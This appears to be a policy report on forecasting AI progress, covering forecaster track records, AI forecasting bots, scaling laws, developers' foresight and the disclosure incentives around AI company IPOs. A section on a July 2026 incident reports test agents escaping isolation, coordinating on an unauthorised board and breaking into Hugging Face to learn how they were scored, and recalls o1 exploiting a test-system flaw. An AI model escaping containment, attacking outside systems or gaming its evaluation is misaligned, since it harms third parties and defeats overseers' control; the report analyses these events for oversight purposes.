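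Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat the crude rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The participants were not generally pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

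Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The results therefore give officials little help in deciding whose long-range warnings to believe.

Researchers' forecasts in surveys depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for dates, and gave the other half fixed dates and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

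The much later date of 2116 came from asking about occupations instead of tasks, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and had named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made full automation seem harder, but Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap.

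Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, it moved another 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasts for specific tasks, which are steps towards that goal, changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

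The 2023 respondents were much too cautious about one of the hardest steps. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, three years after the survey. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof found while working with the company's model Claude.

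At least some experts on a newer panel came closer. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute is questioning AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Sarma and colleagues report that, in the first results, one quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. If the Riemann proof counts, the two groups' Brier scores on that question are 0.04 and 0.49.

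The panel's forecasts are also easy to misread. One question asked participants to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, and the first write-up treated the answers as direct probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the write-up after outside readers objected, according to an update in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

Forecasts for a single year have done better. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people, run from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. They were mostly readers of the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

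| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
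| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced a model that scored 24 per cent while the survey was still open. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though these respondents were unusually confident in AI. The revenue figure they started from was several months old, but correcting it would not have eliminated the error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

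Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They put the chance of a rise at 60 per cent for cyber security, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time. Nobody could score a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. A ministry should therefore avoid questions that a company can settle or cancel by changing its own definitions.

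As in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show who was right about the long term. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Trend-based forecasts for 2026 have held up fairly well so far. Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest METR time horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 27 hours in November. She also forecast 169 on Epoch AI's combined index of test scores, and Epoch AI put the best model at 174 that month. Both forecasts were slightly low but close enough to use for planning.

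### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can now make forecasts. A typical forecasting bot is a model with access to news and web searches, plus software that prompts it to research a question, make several estimates and combine them.

Metaculus tests these bots against people on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the second quarter of 2025, it gave 348 questions to 54 bot-makers and had ten professional forecasters answer 96 of them. The professionals won by about 20 points per question, where zero means the two sides did equally well. In spring 2026, when Metaculus ran 173 bots on 297 questions, the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points by summer. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

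That result applies to a team of the ten best bots. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points. An office that picks a forecasting service at random, or averages all the services it can find, probably won't match the professionals.

Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, few enough that luck matters a good deal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer contest, AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

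Some of the commentary comes from interested parties. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*. Its objection is still serious. An AI that can see market prices may score well by staying close to them, and will then overreact whenever the market does. Few of a ministry's questions about future AI have an active market, so the ministry needs to know how well AI systems forecast without market prices.

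For a small office, the larger change may be that forecasts cost less. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One bot read Amharic election results in PDF files to answer a question about Ethiopia. An office that could once afford a handful of expert forecasts a year can now get dozens in a week and ask what would make each event more or less likely.

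Staff would then spend most of their time writing precise questions, checking the evidence behind surprising answers and keeping scores. They could copy the layout of Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets expert, crowd and AI probabilities side by side with the reasoning from three AI forecasting companies. When the sources disagree widely, a person should find out why.

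The evidence for the bots' accuracy comes mainly from questions that resolve within months, so it does not justify trusting their dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but many bots run on models made by the companies that a ministry wants to ask about. If several bots share an underlying model, their agreement is weak confirmation.

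### Which signals deserve weight

Sarma and colleagues rank six common signals about the pace of AI, rating each for consistency and independence. They did not test whether the signals predict well. The right-hand column below compares each rating with the record.

| Signal | RAND's rating | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | High | Steady growth since 2010, though more power does not guarantee any particular ability |
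| Capital investment | High | Very large, but partly driven by fear of falling behind rivals |
| Direction in which expected dates move | High | Earlier across several methods, but often only after a breakthrough |
| Scaling laws, which link computing power and data to performance | Medium | Consistent over a wide range, but mainly for how well models predict text |
| Specific dates | Low | Can double with the format of the question |
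| Economic effects | Low | Forecasters missed AI revenue by almost half within a year |

The rating for investment looks too generous. The biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of what they say. Investment is still useful for projecting computing power two or three years ahead, because companies commit money to data centres well before the centres open.

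Forecasts from outside the companies have moved earlier, but the size of the change differs almost threefold. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus date for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2033. Updates to Cotra's model made its central date about two decades earlier, and the date from the survey of researchers became 13 years earlier. These forecasts are less independent than they look, because forecasters read one another's work and react to the same model releases.

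A revised forecast can also come too late to be a warning. The date researchers forecast barely moved in the six years before ChatGPT, then jumped earlier in the year after it. Some revisions also push the date later. In late 2025, *AI 2027*'s lead author moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

Forecasters who had already used all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise their dates later as earlier. Most revisions since 2020 have moved the dates earlier, so the old dates were probably too late, and today's may be too. An official could reasonably plan for somewhat earlier dates than the published medians. Subtracting a fixed number of years would be harder to justify, because forecasters may have already learned from their past revisions.

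How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. A government choosing whether to set up a team to test for dangerous capabilities needs to know only that abilities are growing quickly and that the computing power for further growth is on order. But no outside forecast is reliable enough for lawmakers to use in choosing a year to write into a statute.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

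Forecasts can alter the events they describe, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Their main example is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chipmakers then planned around that rate, because any firm that fell behind it would lose to its rivals. Moore later called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

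A forecast of AGI by 2030 could similarly attract money and researchers to the companies trying to build it. A government that publishes that date adds its own authority to the forecast. Forecasts of slow progress can reduce investment or make officials complacent.

Warnings can prevent what they predict. Suppose an analyst gives a 60 per cent chance that attackers using AI will shut down a hospital network by the end of 2028. The health ministry repairs the network because of this forecast, and no shutdown occurs. The analyst's Brier score on that question is 0.36, worse than the 0.01 of a colleague who said 10 per cent and whose forecast led to no repairs. An office that promotes people on their scores alone would gradually lose those who give useful warnings.

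Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions instead. The analyst might put the chance of a shutdown at 60 per cent if the ministry leaves the network alone and 15 per cent if it completes the repairs by June 2027. The difference of 45 percentage points is an estimate of how much the repairs would reduce the risk, which the ministry can compare with their cost. The ministry can later score the forecast for the option it chose, but it cannot check the other one.

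These questions need careful wording. If the ministry usually repairs a network only after spotting signs of an attack, repairs are evidence of danger, and a good forecaster might give a higher chance of a shutdown with repairs than without them. The office can avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the ministry picked the network at random or followed a schedule set before any warning arrived.

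## What developers can and cannot foresee

Frontier developers can use measurements of their unreleased models to forecast quite precisely how well their next model will predict text. They know much less about which abilities will come with that improvement, how agents will behave in large groups, or what customers will do with the model.

### Predicting the loss

The fragments of text that a model predicts in pretraining are tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers call the average error the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

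L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47 per cent. Researchers also call this measure log-perplexity.

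In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. A common form of this scaling law is:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

C is the computing power used in training. L∞ is the lowest loss any model can reach, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate L∞ and the constants a and b from experiments. Plotted against C on logarithmic scales, the loss above L∞ forms a straight line, so a developer can train several small models, draw the line and extend it to predict the loss of a large one.

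Suppose the floor is 0.5, a is 1, b is 0.1 and C is measured in multiples of the smallest run. Runs of size 1, 10 and 100 would have losses of 1.50, 1.29 and 1.13, and a run of size 10,000 should reach 0.90. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a fifth of the remaining loss above the floor, so each further improvement of the same size takes more computing power than the last.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4 and described the results in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. Its staff trained smaller models the same way, with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any results from it, they predicted very accurately what GPT-4's final loss would be on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

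GPT-4's developers also tried to predict its ability to solve short programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of its computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got almost everything right.

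A scaling law also applies to only one recipe, meaning a particular model design, training method and mix of data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public model designs, training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The largest models may behave differently, but a developer who relied on a curve from 2019 would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for a good model in 2025. The start-up Magic reports a larger jump in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), saying its recipe matches a leading Chinese open model with about one fiftieth of the computing power. A developer can fit a new curve once it has a better recipe, but it cannot use the old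 curve to predict when someone will find one.

### The break in OpenAI's record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured on a fixed set of the company's own code after the model was pretrained. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

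In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysts Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extrapolated the earlier trend in February would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, but at the new rate it fell by about 0.12.

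The scaling law makes this more surprising. If computing power grows at a steady percentage rate, each year's growth removes the same fraction of what remains, so the annual fall should get smaller. Unless the measurement is misleading, OpenAI must have increased computing power much faster than before, improved its recipe, or both.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company solved the problem around March 2026, then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power it had not yet been able to use. If so, the fast period may end once the backlog is gone. AI may also have helped with the research. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining, and that the share of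 two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed unaided rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October.

The measurement may also be at fault. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used little test data and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot alone explain a bend in 2026. But longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the bend.

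Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. If the points lay on one curve, it would mean OpenAI had mainly used more computing power. If they fell below the old curve, it would mean OpenAI had a better training recipe. OpenAI's staff can make that plot, and they would learn much more about 2027 from it than a ministry can from the public one.

### Why a low loss does not identify abilities

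According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the 2026 rate, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate. The forecast is fairly precise about the loss but does not specify what the new capabilities will be. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

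One difficulty is that the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular ability. A lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 60 per cent, so it gets all ten right with a loss of 0.51. The second gives nine of the correct answers a probability of 99 per cent and the tenth 40 per cent, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.10.

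Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Consider a problem with ten steps, where one mistake ruins the answer:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the whole problem |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Some AI abilities take developers by surprise because they score only complete answers, when scoring each step would have shown the ability coming. But staff have to know which steps to measure, and customers still experience a sudden change. Willison thought such a change happened with two models released in late 2025, which were only somewhat better than earlier ones but could solve much harder coding problems.

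Training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

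Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, Ivanov estimated that scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent of the overall rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

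Loss can also start falling much faster without a matching break in combined indexes of test scores, as happened with OpenAI's models in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers tentatively attribute this gap to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

A developer can allow for some of this by testing often. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the frontier, calls for using scaling laws to forecast when a model will cross a danger threshold. It also calls for full tests whenever effective computing power has grown fourfold, and at least every six months, because improvements after training can make an existing model more capable.

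### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cyber-security skills of AI agents that it believed it had isolated. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

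OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so it almost certainly expected them to have some. Its staff did not foresee that the isolation would fail and that hundreds of agents would cooperate against an outside company. Tests of single agents provide little evidence about such cooperation. A group of 1,200 agents has about 720,000 possible pairs, and each agent can share what it finds with all the others.

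The company had an earlier warning on a much smaller scale. Its safety report on o1, published in September 2024, described a security test in which the target had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to get the answer anyway. Staff therefore knew that a model might attack the test instead of solving it. It was harder to imagine the same behaviour from many agents with better skills and a way out to the internet.

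Training seems to have worked only where it covered the situation. Wallstreetcn's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a commentary on an essay by Pachocki, says the agents did not try to trick people during the attack but ignored most other limits. It also quotes Pachocki admitting that the results of large training runs often astonish OpenAI's researchers.

Customers also find uses that developers did not plan. In November 2026, AI systems solved a series of open problems in combinatorics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that some of the solutions came from a 16-year-old who ran her own set of AI tools on a laptop. No developer could have learned from internal tests that she would try this, and someone with worse intentions could be equally inventive.

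### How company predictions turned out

Company leaders have made many public predictions. The table grades some of the best-known as of early December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, March 2021 | Within five years, programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" | Right |
| Altman, same essay | AI will do "almost everything, including making new scientific discoveries", in the decades after about 2031 | Too cautious about discoveries, which came by 2026 |
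| Yann LeCun, Meta, January 2022 | A model trained only on text is "never gonna learn" that an object on a table moves with the table | Too cautious; chatbots could explain this within about a year |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | A substantial risk that in two to three years AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" for biological attacks | Roughly right about the risk, on the companies' own assessments |
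| Elon Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Too early for the software industry as a whole |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Open, with part of the definition met |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Open until 2030 |
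| Altman, June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Right |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | Open |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | An avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable "as soon as 2027" | Open |

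These are prominent statements, not a random sample, so the proportion that came true is weak evidence about company leaders in general. Almost none included a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated for the group. Because Pachocki said "conceivably", his statement would be hard to prove wrong even if nothing happened in 2027.

Anthropic's prediction is easier to check because the company defined powerful AI. The definition included intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and the ability to work alone for hours, days or even weeks. AI has produced mathematics of that quality, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours. But METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluation designs useful, so the "most disciplines" part looks doubtful for early 2027.

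OpenAI's research intern is a harder case. In September 2026 the company reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a human (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*), and Kahn (2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*) says the comparison was with OpenAI's human researchers. This measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. Huxiu reports that in October the agents could complete only 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. An intern may need that much help too, but OpenAI set the target, chose the measure and graded the result itself.

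The predictions in the table that were most clearly wrong concerned general intelligence and how widely people would use AI. Errors in predicting specific abilities included both overestimates and underestimates. A ministry should give more weight to a developer's claim about what its next model will do than to its claim about what employers will do with it.

### Where insiders have been nearer the truth

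Staff at AI developers have sometimes known about an important change more than a year before outsiders did. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project made OpenAI confident that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The public first saw such a model, o1, in September 2024.

That knowledge would have greatly improved a forecast. According to Epoch AI, the best models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year on its index, while the best models after o1 gained 14. An outsider who extended the slower trend from September 2024 would have expected a top score of about 140 by December 2025, when the best model scored 155.

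Amodei's 2023 warning about biological weapons also looks more accurate than the outside forecasts that followed it. The survey respondents who forecast 2025 gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for such weapons, which it did. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help. Neither event proves that the models could have enabled an attack, because the companies were applying their own standards.

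Officials should still be careful with the insiders' record. Pachocki described the 2023 result three years later, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other projects inspired similar confidence and then failed. People who expected rapid progress were also more likely to found or join these companies. Their successful predictions may therefore reflect one correct belief, that larger models and more training would keep working. If that stopped being true, their later predictions could all fail at once.

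Each developer also sees only its own models in detail. The blogger nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024, but not until late 2025 at Anthropic. In 2024, Anthropic's own results would have given its staff little sign of the change at OpenAI. Despite this advantage, OpenAI had two years of trouble with pretraining, if gw's account is right. A scaling law predicts the result of a successful training run, but not whether engineers can make the run succeed.

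For abilities that might appear within about 18 months, a developer's evidence probably deserves more weight than an outsider's trend line. Beyond that, developers are forecasting models they have not begun to train. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026) summarises Pachocki's view that AI will take over the improvement of AI within a few years, which he bases on internal results. Officials have reason to prepare for that possibility, but they cannot tell from the public essay whether the results support his timeline.

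### Questions that staff may not ask

Developers foresee less than they could because their daily work keeps their attention on a narrow set of questions. Few studies have examined this directly inside AI companies, but the pressures are easy to see.

Developers have little time to study each model before the next one comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Epoch AI, with a new numbered version every eight weeks on average. A six-month study of one version's effects on schools would finish about three versions later. Staff who must approve the next release will understandably prefer a test that takes a week.

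Product plans influence what staff measure. OpenAI calculated its published model losses on its own code, a sensible choice for a company that sells coding agents and wants AI to speed up its research. Those losses are much less informative about medical advice or a language with few speakers. A company's plans also make some predictions easier, because it will put staff and computing power into the abilities it has decided to build. The side effects of those abilities don't get the same attention unless someone is responsible for them.

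The people making these judgements often know one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers at both companies helped to develop the original scaling laws. When the two companies' leaders agree about the future, they are partly drawing on the same training and early experience. Colleagues with the same data still often disagree about dates, such as when AI will automate research, but they may all fail to ask what a benefits office would do if applications suddenly tripled.

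Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology into AI forecasting to challenge the field's shared assumptions. The people who run public services may be just as useful to a government team. An engineer at a developer can estimate when an agent will be able to find flaws in hospital software, but the hospital's staff know which wards could keep working if that software failed, and for how long.

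## What commercial incentives keep developers from saying

Developers' private evidence helps a government only if they share it, and their interests distort what they share. A company can gain money, recruits and prestige by announcing that a major advance is close, but it can lose lawsuits, contracts or a technical lead if it gives details. It may therefore describe the same model differently to different people.

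### How the audience changes the message

In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described two companies trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI had just announced that its Astra model would soon be widely available, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber security abilities because it had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold in that area. Investors could take the announcement as news of a powerful product, while officials could see it as a sign of restraint.

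The table shows which way a company's interests would push its statements. It is a starting point, since companies and executives differ.

| Audience | Reasons to speak | Reasons to hold back | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, before a share offering | A higher valuation | Legal limits on publicity | Optimistic about abilities and demand |
| Investors, in the offering document | Protection from lawsuits | Frightening buyers | Many dangers, few probabilities |
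| Regulators | Influence over the rules | Investigations and restrictions | Frank about distant risks, vague about recent failures |
| Customers | Sales | Delayed purchases | Optimistic about today's product, quiet about the next one |
| Rivals | Prestige, and attracting their staff | Losing a technical lead | Results without methods |

An official can correct for commercial bias in a company's announcements with simple arithmetic. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software. If that ability would sell well, the company might announce it in 90 per cent of cases where the model has it and, by exaggerating, in 60 per cent of cases where it does not. The announcement should then raise her estimate only to 39 per cent.

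If the ability would instead bring costly restrictions, the company might announce it 30 per cent of the time when the model has it and 3 per cent of the time when it does not. An announcement should raise her estimate to 81 per cent. Silence should lower it only to 24 per cent, because the company would probably have stayed silent anyway. These percentages are invented, but the two announcements would still differ under most reasonable changes to them.

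Developers can benefit from warning that their products are dangerous. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them frighteningly good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) suggested that Anthropic's campaigning on regulation might also help it recruit safety-minded researchers, while reducing its influence in Washington. A company's general warning about powerful AI is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than its account of a specific mistake it made.

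### The law of a share offering

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. Section 5 of the US Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company from offering shares before it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Publicity that raises interest in the shares can count as an offer.

Rule 135 allows a company to publish a short notice of a planned share offering. Anthropic published one on 1 June 2026, saying that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, that it had not set a price or the number of shares, and that the sale would depend on market conditions. Under Rule 169, an unlisted company may also keep publishing the factual business information it regularly gives to customers, but this exemption does not cover forward-looking information. A cautious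 lawyer might therefore delete a forecast of next year's models from a blog post but leave in this year's prices.

The law lets a company meet large investors privately to gauge demand, so they can learn more than the public, and a pension fund may hear a developer's plans before a ministry does. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts its formal presentations to investors.

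Anthropic still spoke publicly about AI despite these limits. Bloomberg reported that within days of the June notice, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if rivals agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet.

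Once a company files a registration statement to sell shares, its main worry is liability. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from misleading them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and banks can avoid liability by proving they investigated carefully. If investors paid $100 a share in the offering and the shares are worth $60 when they sue, they can claim up to $40 a share, unless the company proves something else caused the fall.

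In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that can protect companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. A company is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the result, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering".

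Alphabet and Microsoft can use the safe harbour when they forecast AI progress because they are already listed. Anthropic and OpenAI cannot use it for their IPOs, but they can still rely on an older doctrine, under which courts may dismiss a claim if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. A company preparing an IPO therefore has a strong reason to attach many warnings and avoid dates.

SEC rules require the warnings anyway, because a registration statement must describe the material factors that make the investment risky. Lawyers tend to include everything, since leaving out a risk that later occurs can be expensive and adding a paragraph costs almost nothing. If the discussion exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages.

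Courts have also let investors sue companies for presenting something as only a possibility when it had already happened. This helps explain the awkward statement in Anthropic's filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An official reading such a document should look for the words "have been", because they distinguish events that have already happened from those that only might.

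Securities law gives developers little reason to disclose how many people their largest risks could harm. US courts decide whether an uncertain event is material to shareholders by weighing its probability against its size. But a shareholder can lose no more than her stake, so an accident that bankrupts the developer costs her the same whether it kills nobody or a million people.

### What Anthropic told investors

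Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. The risk section has about 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, while Meta's had 15,600. The length alone means little, since companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a scholar of IPOs, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

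The warning of human extinction is more unusual. Anthropic wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company mentions this danger only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays it down to look like a normal company. The wording does allow Anthropic to report the concern without saying whether it shares it.

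That sentence also gives no probability, though Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe in terms of liability, regulation and reputation. This was about half right, since Anthropic named the catastrophe but presented the risks as threats to its business.

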